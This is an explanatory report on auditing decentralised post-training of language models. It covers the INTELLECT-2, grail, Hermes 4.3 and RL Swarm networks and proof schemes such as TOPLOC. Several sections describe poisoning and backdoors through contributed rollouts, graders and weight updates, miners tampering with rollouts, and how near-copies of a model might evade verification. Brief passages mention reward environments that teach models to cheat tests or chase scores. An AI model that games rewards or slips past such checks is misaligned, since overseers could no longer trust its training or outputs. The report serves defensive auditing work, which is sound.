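# Accountability and Auditing When Many Outside Contributors Post-Train an AI Model

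## What post-training does and how outsiders take part in it

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after pretraining, its first large training run on text. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in that text. The resulting model can continue any text but doesn't respond to requests in a consistent way. Post-training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions, refuses some of them, reasons in a certain style and acts on certain values. Usually one company does both pretraining and post-training. Some networks now divide part of the work among outside contributors, who are people and organisations that supply material or machines for a training run but don't work for whoever runs it. A few of these networks are permissionless, meaning that anyone can join without showing who they are, so a contributor may be identified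 only by a cryptographic key.

This raises three separate questions: whether each contributor did the work as specified, whether the finished model behaves well, and who is responsible if it does not. A good answer to one does not settle the others. For example, a contributor can run exactly the right program on the right data and still help produce a harmful model because the coordinator (whoever sets a run's recipe, meaning its base model, data, rewards, admission rules and release) chose a bad reward.

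Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain its conduct to someone who can impose consequences. In an audit, someone who did not produce the work, records or model examines them against a stated standard. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system meets a stated requirement, such as being safe enough for a given use.

In his November 2026 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes pretraining as the step that builds a model's latent abilities, which fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then draw out. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with figures that suggest post-training contributes a good deal more than that description may imply. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's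 GPT-4o and o1 predict raw text about equally well, with a pretraining loss near 0.904 for each (lower is better), yet they score 127 and 142.5 on an index of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss of 0.876 but scores only 137. Most of o1's lead therefore has to come from what OpenAI did after pretraining.

### Demonstrations, preferences and checkable rewards

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a request with a good answer and trains it to reproduce that answer. Training raises the probability the model assigns to each token of the answer, given the tokens before it. The model learns to reproduce any flaws in the answer as well as its strengths. According to *WildTrace* (2026), a study of methods for detecting training data, the aim is to make models follow instructions in the desired format and style.

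Learning from preferences starts from comparisons: someone looks at two answers to the same request and picks the better one. One route trains a separate reward model to predict such picks and then trains the main model to score well with it. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model. It takes a question q, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and minimises

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|q)/π₀(y⁺|q) − log π(y⁻|q)/π₀(y⁻|q) ] )

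Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage began. The constant β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model moves towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. Swapping the two labels makes the same formula push the model the other way, so it matters who chooses the preferred answer.

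In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers, called rollouts, and a program checks them, for instance by running a unit test or comparing the result with a known solution. The method needs no example answers to imitate and no opinions about which answers are better. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, that fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste and checkable rewards teach judgment.

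Another model can grade outputs that a program can't check. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) had judge models score each rollout from 0 to 9 and used the scores to train three small chat models. The judges ran on four servers, as many as the training itself used.

Several training methods shape a model's refusals, reasoning style and values, but their influence on each differs. Refusals come mostly from demonstrations of declining and from comparisons that show where declining was the better answer. Reasoning style depends more on rewards from a program that checks only the result, so ways of reasoning that tend to reach right answers become more common. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that fine-tuning can also teach a model to produce increasingly long chains of reasoning, a skill that rarely emerges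 from pretraining alone.

Values are hard to write into a program, so models learn them mainly from preferences and from graders that are models or people. Kaplan, who divides training into pretraining and reinforcement learning, says reinforcement learning teaches models to be helpful, honest and harmless. But training meant to teach skills can also affect values. For example, a coding task whose tests the model can cheat may teach it to cheat, even if nobody intended that. According to IT之家, Kaplan also warns that faulty reward environments can directly produce agents that chase scores or pursue the wrong goals.

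Recent systems string these methods together in many stages, as *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes, so one behaviour may have several origins.

### How one score reaches every token

The most widely used algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. Verma traces it to the DeepSeekMath paper, which introduced it as a cheaper method because it does without a second network to estimate how well an answer is going. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and a grader gives each answer i a reward r_i. The algorithm then computes what it calls the advantage, using the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group:

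A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the model writes 12 answers to a mathematics problem and 3 are correct. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer then scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training makes the three correct answers more likely and the nine wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these scores.

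A correct answer scores higher when fewer answers in its group are correct, so a single correct answer out of 12 would score about +3.32. If all 12 are right or all 12 are wrong, there is no difference to compare, and the group adds nothing to the training. The start-up Prime Intellect discarded such groups in INTELLECT-2, a training run it spread over outside machines, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends.

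Because the score is relative, a grader's mistake about one answer changes the scores of the others. If the grader wrongly passes one of the nine bad answers, four of the 12 now count as correct. That bad answer's score rises from −0.58 to about +1.41, the three good answers' scores fall by almost a fifth to the same value, and the remaining eight fall to −0.71.

GRPO does not identify which step made a solution correct, so it gives every token of an answer the same score. A needless remark at the end gets the same +1.73 as the key line of algebra. If a correct program of 600 tokens ends with 40 tokens recommending an unsafe library, training makes that recommendation more likely too. The advantages in a group add up to zero, which gives some protection. A habit that appears as often in wrong answers as in right ones is discouraged about as much as it is encouraged. But a habit that appears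 mainly in right answers spreads, and contributors can exploit this for poisoning, which means contributing material meant to teach the model something the coordinator does not want.

The later variants that Verma catalogues still give a whole answer one score, including Dr. GRPO, which removes a bias towards long answers. The exception is process supervision, which scores individual steps of the reasoning and requires far more from the grader.

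### Five things an outsider can supply

Even the largest AI laboratories routinely buy help with post-training, so they depend on outsiders for what their models learn. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports that more than half of the training work at Scale AI, a data company that serves DeepMind, Meta and Apple, now involves reinforcement learning, up from probably under a quarter six months earlier. For each kind of task, trainers build an environment for the model to practise in, such as an imitation banking site with nearly every step a user could take. Scale AI's business clients know who it is and can complain to it, whereas a permissionless network depends on outsiders who need not identify themselves.

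What an outsider can do to a model depends on what the outsider supplies.

- Data and preferences. Demonstrations can put in nearly anything that fits in text: a tone, a false fact, or a backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is in the input. Preferences are a blunter instrument, because they shift the balance between answers that already exist.
- Tasks and graders. The task decides what the model practises and the grader decides what counts as success. A faulty grader affects every rollout it scores, so one mistake here can travel much further than one bad demonstration, and it does so even when everybody else is honest.
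- Rollouts. An outsider who runs the current model faithfully adds nothing of their own, since the model is learning from its own attempts. One who edits the text, or takes it from a different model, chooses words that training will reinforce if the grader approves. Contributors may also quite properly work from a copy of the model that is two to five steps old, as Epoch AI explains, so a rollout that does not match the newest version proves nothing by itself.
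- Weight updates. Here the outsider does some of the training and sends back the change in the model's weights. In the pretraining run that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe, each participant trained a copy for 30 steps, compressed the difference and uploaded it, and the network averaged the differences it accepted. An update can in principle alter anything in the model, because it skips the coordinator's own training step. Averaging dilutes it, and Lidin and colleagues also rescaled the updates so that no unusually large one could dominate. An adapter, a small set of added weights that someone trains while the main model stays fixed, is a more contained contribution of the same kind.
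- Computing power. The outsider brings machines and the coordinator's software decides what they do. Honest machines change how fast the model learns and leave what it learns alone. A machine that returns wrong numbers is in effect sending a wrong weight update. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a pretraining system in which each contributed machine holds only one slice of the model's layers, so that its owner never has the whole model.

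Rollouts are probably the easiest of these to assign to outsiders. A rollout is a piece of text that one machine can generate alone, whereas weight updates are large and must be combined on a schedule. Generating rollouts also takes much of the computation. In INTELLECT-2, according to Epoch AI, the machines that generated rollouts used four times as much computing power as the ones that did the training.

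### Distributed and decentralised training

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, separate two arrangements that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, a central entity controls training across several physically distant sites, and they give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. In decentralised training, a community provides the computing power and no central entity coordinates the work. The terms are not always used this way, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* applies "decentralized" to a 10-gigawatt run on data centres near 23 gas power plants, all working as a single cluster.

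The two cases differ greatly in accountability because a company with 23 sites still has one management and one set of records, while a community of independent owners has neither unless someone sets them up.

However, no existing network strictly meets the definition of decentralised training. Kryś and colleagues say that no training protocol had become fully decentralised when they wrote. Most designs keep a server through which all copies of the model synchronise, or an organisation that hands out tasks and monitors the machines. Avraham and colleagues call their run permissionless and write that no single entity orchestrates the cluster, yet a single component, the Authorizer, admits every machine, and their company, Pluralis Research, hosts the services that save and monitor the run. It is more useful to call training decentralised whenever independent parties supply the parts, and to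 treat how much a coordinator still controls as a separate question. Kryś and colleagues' warning that there may be "no obvious point of accountability or intervention" concerns a true peer-to-peer network, whereas accountability or intervention can at least start with the coordinator where one exists.

### How large decentralised training is

The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps it takes. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs grew 5-fold a year. The largest decentralised pretraining runs used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what the biggest models took. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up with frontier runs in about five and a half years.

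Epoch AI doubts that they will hold, mainly because it is hard to gather enough machines. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. An investment the size of Bitcoin's hardware, some $30 billion, could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that the networks have room to grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold, and concludes that they are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. Slow connections are a smaller obstacle. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, the naive method would need 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, but participants can compress what they send and send it hundreds of times less often with only a modest loss of quality.

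The runs published in 2026 are consistent with that doubt. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that estimate, Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens, used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Pluralis-8B, which 330 contributed machines trained over 40 days with the Agora system, used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. Neither exceeds the range that Epoch AI had already counted, whereas another year of 20-fold growth would have meant a run of around 10²⁵ FLOP. Still, two runs are only weak evidence of a slowdown.

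0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, has a rival claim to the record. It announced that it had trained a model of 107 billion parameters in July 2025, using technology it developed with China Mobile. The claim comes from the company itself, and the parameter count does not show how much computing the run took or whether independent parties owned the machines.

The largest training run known to Epoch AI is still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times Covenant-72B. But IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many took considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, relays a clarification that this figure includes post-training. Against those models, the gap is closer to 200-fold. A commenter suspects that Anthropic's strongest models used more, which seems likely given the word "most".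 Even so, a network that uses a few hundred times less compute than the largest runs may be closer to useful frontier abilities than the thousandfold figure suggests.

The size of these pretraining runs is a poor guide to post-training. The anonymous participants in Covenant-72B had no part in the fine-tuning that made it a chat model; Lidin and colleagues did that separately, on 14.8 billion tokens. INTELLECT-2, by contrast, started from the existing model QwQ-32B and used more than 800 outside machines to generate rollouts for further training, which made it the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run that Epoch AI knew of. A network that starts with a strong open-weight model avoids the cost of building one and needs only enough computing power to change how the model behaves.

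## Who controls what in four training networks

The four networks differ in who makes the coordinator's choices and who does the computing. In INTELLECT-2 and grail, a company made nearly all the choices, while outsiders' machines generated the rollouts. A company also made the main choices for Hermes 4.3, but it is unclear who owned the machines that trained it. RL Swarm gives its participants more control, because each trains and keeps a separate model.

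### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2 in May 2025. As Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe, the company started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba had already trained with reinforcement learning. It chose 285,000 tasks with checkable answers, of which 259,000 were mathematics problems and 26,000 were Python exercises. It also decided what to reward. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, minus a penalty for missing a requested length:

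r_total = r_task − α · |l_target − l|

Here l is the length of the answer in tokens, l_target is the length the prompt asked for, and α is 0.0003. A correct answer that misses its target by 1,000 tokens scores 0.7, and one that misses by more than about 3,300 tokens scores less than a wrong answer that hits its target. By choosing α, the company decided how much correctness to trade for control over how long the model reasons. The length penalties fell slowly during training, and the model had not learned to keep to its token budget when the run ended.

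Each training step went like this:

1. Relay servers sent the newest weights to the outsiders' machines, which took about 14 minutes.
2. Each machine drew its questions using a seed computed from its own address, the step number and the number of files it had already submitted, so its owner could not pick easy ones.
3. The machines wrote 16 answers to each of 256 questions and uploaded them with their rewards.
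4. Validators, which are participants that check other participants' work, examined the files. Prime Intellect treated these machines as trusted. One of their checks was TOPLOC, a way to confirm which model had produced an answer.
5. The company's own cluster learned from the accepted files and produced new weights.

Anyone with suitable hardware could install the software and register. A central server, the orchestrator, then invited the machine and gave it work. If a validator rejected a file, the network evicted the machine and confiscated a deposit from its owner, a penalty called slashing. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 suppliers of computing power, nearly all under names such as plabs and @oldmankotaro.

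Prime Intellect wrote the graders but did not run all of them. Outside contributors' machines ran the unit tests on code answers and reported the rewards. Jaghouar and colleagues describe only one check on those rewards, which is that the numbers must fall within set bounds. A 1 reported in place of a 0 would pass that check, so a dishonest contributor could apparently have got a wrong program rewarded.

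The finished model scored only slightly differently from QwQ-32B on the five benchmarks the company published. It rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a coding test, and barely moved on two others. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, it fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Jaghouar and colleagues think this is probably because they trained only on mathematics and code, which would mean the choice of data changed behaviour that nobody meant to change.

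### Grail

Templar runs grail on Bittensor, a blockchain network that supplies identities and payments. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a division of work much like INTELLECT-2's. Paid contributors, called miners, generate rollouts, validators check them, and one central trainer updates the model. Templar chose the base model (Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct) and 7,000 training problems from a public mathematics dataset.

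Templar divides the work into windows of about six minutes. Miners write rollouts in one window, and validators check them in the next while the trainer learns from them. A miner who cheats can therefore influence one window of training before anyone notices. Templar accepts this delay to keep all the machines busy, and limits the damage by using rollouts only from miners with a good record. It reports that cheating within a single window did not destabilise learning.

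Grail is stricter than INTELLECT-2 about rewards. Its validators recompute the reward of each rollout they sample and compare it with the one the miner reported. A miner that fails to prove it used the right model is banned for about two hours.

Templar also controls which valid rollouts the model learns from. Miners produce three to four times as many as the trainer can use. The trainer discards groups in which every answer earned the same reward, then ranks the rest partly by reward per token. That ranking favours short correct answers over long ones, so it can shape the model's reasoning style even though it isn't part of the data or the grader.

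Miners may run any hardware and software. A single A100 processor running the standard program produces about 128 rollouts per window, while the most productive miner delivers over 7,000. The payment rule rewards this concentration, so a few participants may supply much of the text even if many have joined.

In Templar's reported run, the model received about 320 updates over 100 windows, and the share of problems it solved at the first attempt rose from about 3% to 41%. On outside tests, the original model, given four worked examples, scored 57.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 12.7% on the harder MATH. The trained model scored 72.2% and 47.6% with no worked examples. A conventional run with similar settings did about as well, but the published comparison covers only one run of each kind, and Templar warns against reading much into it.

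The model probably learned less about mathematics than these gains suggest. Alibaba, using different prompts, reported scores of about 73% on GSM8K and 55% on MATH for the original model. Much of the training may have taught the model to format its answers as the tests require. The run did achieve its main purpose, which was to show that the network can train a model.

### Hermes 4.3 on Psyche

Nous Research trained Hermes 4.3 on Psyche, a network it built to link machines in different data centres over the internet. Each machine computes updates to the model's weights and exchanges them in compressed form with the others. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, keeps track of the training run.

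Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes such runs as coordinated "with no human intermediary". This can be true only of how a run is carried out, because people at Nous Research decided what the run was for. They picked ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B-Base as the base model, put together about 5 million training samples and released the result. The training was supervised fine-tuning on examples the company had selected, so no grader scored rollouts.

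The company also wanted a model that refuses less. According to the *Hermes 4.3* model card, Nous Research created RefusalBench, a benchmark that measures how often a model answers requests that other models commonly refuse. Hermes 4.3 answered 74.6% of them without reasoning and 72.3% with it, compared with 11.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 15.4% for Anthropic's Opus 4.1. Nous Research counts a high score as success, though someone testing for misuse might count many of the same answers as failures.

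It is less clear how much outsiders contributed to Hermes 4.3. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* puts the number of machines at 24 but doesn't identify their owners. If the company or its partners owned them all, Hermes 4.3 is an example of distributed computing, but outsiders may have contributed nothing to it.

The project is useful here because Nous Research trained the model twice, once on Psyche and once on a conventional cluster, and released both versions. The Psyche version scored higher on all 12 benchmarks in the model card, by 2.2 points on average. The gap was 0.4 points on SimpleQA (a test of factual recall), 1.3 on AIME 2024, 4.0 on IFEval and 5.0 on MuSR (a test of reasoning over long stories).

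Those gains may not be due to dispersed computing. The two runs also used different optimisers (the procedures that turn errors into weight changes), and there was only one run of each kind.

 The comparison therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that spreading the work over Psyche did not visibly cost the model any ability.

The model card does not give separate refusal scores for the two versions, so it does not show whether their values differ. If the company's data determined how often the model refuses, the two versions should score about the same on RefusalBench. Both are public, so anyone with the hardware could check.

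### RL Swarm and SAPO

Gensyn's RL Swarm has no shared model. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes its training method, Swarm sAmpling Policy Optimization (SAPO). In each round, each participant's model writes several answers to each of its own questions. The participant broadcasts some of these questions to the others, along with the answers, the correct solutions and the rules for checking them. It then draws I questions with their answers from its own pool and J from everyone else's, scores all the answers with its own grader, and updates its own model. When J = 0, this is ordinary reinforcement learning done alone.

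Participants exchange plain text, so their models can be of different kinds. Each model learns from other participants' answers as if it had generated them itself, no matter how unlikely it was to produce them.

Amico and colleagues tested the method on eight copies of a model with 0.5 billion parameters, using logic and arithmetic puzzles that a program can check. Every model trained on eight questions' worth of answers per round, and only the mix changed:

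| Own / borrowed | Total reward | Gain over no sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 8 / 0 | 561.79 | – |
| 6 / 2 | 854.43 | 52% |
| 4 / 4 | 1,093.31 | 95% |
| 2 / 6 | 945.87 | 68% |

Heavy borrowing made learning unstable, with models repeatedly gaining and losing skills. The comparison is also somewhat biased towards sharing, because models that borrowed could skip groups of answers that carried no learning signal, while models that worked alone had to train on everything they wrote. Some of the gain may therefore come from the filtering.

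A public trial with thousands of participants gave a more mixed result. Gensyn ran a central judge that sent each model questions and scored the replies. The 0.5-billion-parameter models did better in the swarm than alone after about 175 rounds, but the stronger 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did about equally well either way. Participants borrowed at random, without filtering.

SAPO is designed to let every participant choose the model, the data and the grader, but in the swarms that Gensyn ran, the company made most of those choices. According to *RL Swarm*, Gensyn's guide for participants, the software assigns a model to suit the user's hardware, though users may substitute their own. In CodeZero, the later version for coding, users run only the models that solve problems. Other models write the problems, and a frozen model, which is no longer trained, grades the solutions.

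According to Gensyn's *CodeZero*, that grader scores the code's structure, formatting and predicted correctness without running it, so a program that merely looks right can earn a reward. Gensyn's documents are inconsistent about which model does the grading: the guide lists Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, while the CodeZero page lists Qwen3 with 4 billion. An auditor would need to establish which is correct before examining the rewards any further.

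Each participant decides whether to release their model and can upload it to a public site. A safety test of one model would be weak evidence about the others, since participants may start from different models and train on different samples.

Gensyn has since stopped running swarms. Gensyn's *RL Swarm (Paused)* directs visitors to swarms run by the community, or to Delphi, a market that Gensyn (2026) launched in April, where people bet on the answers to questions. Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* describes a network built around such markets and the AI models that settle them. The swarm software remains public, so others can still start a swarm and make the choices Gensyn used to make.

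### When outsiders write the tasks, graders or answers

Outsiders can have more influence by supplying what the model learns from. After INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect invited people to contribute tasks and graders, and in August 2025 it announced its Environments Hub, an open exchange for them. An environment bundles a dataset, any tools the model may use and a measure of success, as MPost's *Prime Intellect Lab Goes Live As General Availability Platform For End-To-End Training* explains, so whoever writes one supplies both the task and the grader. Meta and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a similar project, OpenEnv, in October 2025. It gives environments a common interface so that different training programs can use them.

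*INTELLECT-3* (2025) reports that Prime Intellect trained a 106-billion-parameter model on up to 512 H200 processors, using environments from its hub. The company chose which environments to include, so an outsider could offer a grader but not add it to the run. Many other developers now have to make that choice. By July 2026 Prime Intellect had more than 6,000 customers for its computing and training tools, according to SVDaily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026).

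In OpenAssistant, a project organised by the German non-profit LAION, outsiders wrote the answers themselves. More than 13,000 volunteers produced about 160,000 messages in 35 languages, which the project published in 2023. They wrote both the user and assistant messages, and they rated and ranked one another's replies. The organisers wrote guidelines for a good reply, but the volunteers' tone and judgment went directly into the data. This is nearly the reverse of INTELLECT-2, where outsiders ran the machines but had no say in what a good answer was.

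### Who sets the model's values

These cases roughly test the idea that whoever writes the data and the grader sets a model's values, even if the computing is spread among strangers. The best evidence comes from an older model, Hermes 4 405B, which Nous Research built on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Its model card reports a RefusalBench score of 43.2% without reasoning, against 21.7% for Llama. Both descend from the same pretrained model, so the difference must come from post-training. Hermes 4.3 kept the low-refusal aim when Nous Research moved the computing to Psyche, and it scored higher still, although it also had a different base model.

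The idea leaves out whoever made the base model. INTELLECT-2 trained on mathematics and some code, and grail trained on mathematics. Neither dataset was meant to teach refusals, so their models' refusals probably come mostly from Alibaba's earlier training. Alibaba or ByteDance made the base model in all four networks, but neither company took part in the runs or is accountable for the resulting models.

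It also assumes that outsiders generate rollouts honestly. Some grail miners changed the first few words of an answer to include the solution, and the reasoning that followed became much shorter because there was nothing left to work out. A model trained on enough of these rollouts could learn to skip its reasoning, even though Templar hadn't asked for that. Templar added a check on word probabilities to catch this tampering.

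In a swarm, one participant's grader can influence another participant's model. Amico and colleagues mention an image-generating swarm in which some participants rewarded only beauty and others only a good match with the description. The resulting models produced images that met both criteria. Amico and colleagues report no numbers, so this is suggestive at best, but it is what one would expect when models learn from each other's work.

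I think the idea is roughly right for a network whose coordinator writes the data and rechecks the rewards, but less so where participants do their own grading.

There is little evidence either way, because none of the four projects published a safety evaluation with its release, and their only measure of values is RefusalBench.

| | INTELLECT-2 | Grail | Hermes 4.3 on Psyche | RL Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
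| Base model | Prime Intellect | Templar | Nous Research | Gensyn by default; participants may substitute |
| Data | Prime Intellect | Templar | Nous Research | Gensyn, in its own swarms |
| Grader | Prime Intellect wrote it; outsiders ran the code tests | Templar wrote it; validators recompute a sample | None during the run | Gensyn, in its own swarms |
| Rollouts | Outsiders | Paid miners | None | Participants |
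| Weight updates | Prime Intellect's cluster | Templar's trainer | 24 machines, owners not stated | Each participant, for one model |
| Admission | Open; the orchestrator invites suitable machines | Open to Bittensor identities; bans for failed checks | Not stated for this run | Open, with an email or similar login |
| Release | Prime Intellect | Templar | Nous Research | Each participant |
| Safety evaluation | None reported | None reported | None reported; RefusalBench rewards answering | None reported |
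| State in late 2026 | Run finished; the company sells training tools | Uncertain since its developer, Covenant AI, left Bittensor | Model available; Psyche's current activity unclear | Official swarms paused |

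## Checking that a contributor ran the right model

A validator in INTELLECT-2 or grail receives a finished answer from a contributor's machine and must decide whether the current model generated it. Rerunning the same model on the same question and comparing the words is an unreliable test, because the words often differ even when everyone is honest.

The cause is rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Different processors and programs add in different orders, and a single machine may change its order depending on how many requests it is handling. The differences are tiny, but they can change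 which token the model picks when two are nearly tied, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through the same model and software produced 80 different answers, although the model always picked its most likely token.

A validator therefore has to tolerate small differences, and contributors have a reason to exploit that tolerance. Someone paid per rollout earns more by running a smaller model or by quantising the right one (rounding its weights to fewer bits). *LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes these temptations from experience at Inference.net, whose permissionless network has included up to 10,000 processors. Honest mistakes look much the same. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and made the company's models put Thai or Chinese characters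 into English answers. In training, a careless contributor can do as much damage as a dishonest one, because either way the model learns from text it did not generate.

### Why checking costs less than generating

A model writes an answer one token at a time and can't start a token until it has finished the one before. Once the answer exists, the model can read all of it in a single pass, called prefill, and work out what it would have computed at every position. Karvonen and colleagues put prefill's throughput at three to five times that of generation. Jaghouar and colleagues say their validators can check answers up to 100 times faster than workers generate them. These figures probably measure different things, since a busy server writes many answers at once and wastes less of its capacity than one writing a single long answer.

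Validators can reduce their work further by checking a random sample of files, but sampling is much better at catching repeated cheating than a single instance. If validators check 5% of files, a contributor who cheats on 50 files escapes about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰), while one who cheats on a single file escapes 95% of the time. Sampling is therefore good enough to stop contributors from cheating on a large scale to save money, but less reassuring against someone trying to slip in one harmful batch.

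This kind of check suits training networks. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that methods such as TOPLOC work when the verifier has the model's weights, the full text and the random seed used to generate the answer, which customers of a closed commercial model never have. A training network's validators already have the weights and the text, and the coordinator can assign the seed.

### TOPLOC

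Prime Intellect's method, TOPLOC, compares the model's internal numbers instead of its words. At each token a language model computes a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers, and uses the last layer's version to choose the next token. Two honest machines get slightly different hidden states, but a different model gets very different ones. In INTELLECT-2 the check went like this:

1. The worker downloaded the current weights, computed a checksum and compared it with the one the trainer had published. This protected honest workers from being penalised for a corrupted download.
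2. While the model wrote, the worker's software captured its final hidden states. Every 32 tokens it picked out the largest values, 128 of them in TOPLOC's standard setting, and noted where they were.
3. The software encoded those positions and values as a polynomial, in effect a curve through 128 points, and kept only the curve's coefficients.
4. The worker uploaded the coefficients with the answer. They served as a commitment, a short record that fixes what the worker claims to have computed so that it can't change the claim later.
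5. A trusted validator ran the right model over the finished answer in one pass, found the largest values itself and checked that the worker's curve gave nearly the same numbers.

The method uses the largest values because rounding errors barely affect them. The record is also small. Templar Research puts it at about 8 bytes per token (256 bytes for every 32 tokens), whereas the full hidden state of a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 10 kilobytes per token. The CPU builds the record while the GPU keeps generating, so the proofs slowed the workers by only about 1%, according to Jaghouar and colleagues.

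### The grail proof

Templar's grail proof uses the same idea with half as much data, four bytes per token. For each token the validator checks, the miner takes the 32 hidden-state values furthest from zero and replaces each with a bucket number from −15 to +15 that keeps the value's sign.

The buckets are logarithmic, so they get wider as the values get larger. If each bucket covered a doubling, 40 and 41 would both fall between 32 and 64, while 90 would fall in the next bucket. A small rounding error therefore rarely moves a value into a different bucket, even for the very large values that hidden states sometimes contain.

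The miner then combines the 32 bucket numbers b into one number, called a sketch:

s = r₁b₁ + r₂b₂ + … + r₃₂b₃₂

The coefficients r are whole numbers from −127 to 127, which both sides derive from shared randomness. The validator computes its own sketch and accepts the miner's if the two are close enough. The permitted gap starts at 50 and widens for later tokens, because rounding errors build up over a long answer.

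Suppose there are only three values, with buckets of 12, −9 and 14 and coefficients of 40, −15 and 100. The sketch is then 480 + 135 + 1,400 = 2,015. If rounding moves the 12 up to 13, the sketch becomes 2,055 and still passes, but if it moves the 14 down to 13, the sketch becomes 1,915 and fails at an early token. A shift of one bucket changes the sketch by the size of that value's coefficient, which is more than 50 about 60% of the time. Honest miners can therefore pass reliably only if these shifts are rare. They apparently are, since Templar Research reports that false alarms from this check are "essentially nonexistent".

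### How hard the proof is to forge

Templar also calculates how likely a miner would be to pass by guessing. The largest possible sketch is 32 × 15 × 127 = 60,960, and the smallest is the same number below zero, which makes 121,921 possible values. Even with a generous gap of 100 in either direction, the validator accepts only 201 of them:

201 / 121,921 ≈ 0.16%

The validator checks 16 positions, so the chance of guessing all of them is 0.0016¹⁶, or about 1 in 2¹⁴⁸. Cryptographers call this 148 bits of security, and 128 bits is a common standard.

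The calculation assumes that a cheating miner guesses at random, that all sketches are equally likely and that the 16 positions are independent. But sketches are more likely to be near zero, because positive and negative terms partly cancel out. If all the buckets were around 10 in size, a miner who always answered zero would be right about 1.9% of the time at each position, and the security would fall to about 91 bits. That is still too high to beat by guessing, so the error makes little practical difference.

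More importantly, a real cheat would not guess. They would run a model that resembles the right one but takes less compute, and its hidden states would be similar too. If this substitute matched at 90% of positions, it would pass all 16 about 19% of the time, assuming the positions were independent. The true rate would probably be higher, because a model close enough to pass at one position is likely to pass at the others. The 148 bits therefore show that nobody can forge the proof without a suitable model, but not how often a quantised or slightly altered model would pass. Templar's account of grail-v0 gives no figures for that.

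### Tests with near-copies of the model

Outside researchers have tested TOPLOC in this way, and their results seem to conflict. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) found that TOPLOC caught 82.6% of the manipulations they tried, while their own method caught 96.0%. TOPLOC was nearly perfect on the kinds of tampering its developers had tested, but caught only 62% of cases where a provider had quantised the model to 4 bits. Karvonen and colleagues, however, found that they could use TOPLOC's records to tell a 4-bit model from the original almost perfectly with only a few tokens.

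The threshold probably explains most of the difference. TOPLOC uses a single threshold for all models, and Karvonen and colleagues say this is why it misses small changes. In their own tests, they fitted a separate threshold for each model, using honest and dishonest runs. The record therefore seems to contain the information needed to detect small changes, and a coordinator that calibrates the check on its own model and its contributors' hardware should do considerably better than 62%.

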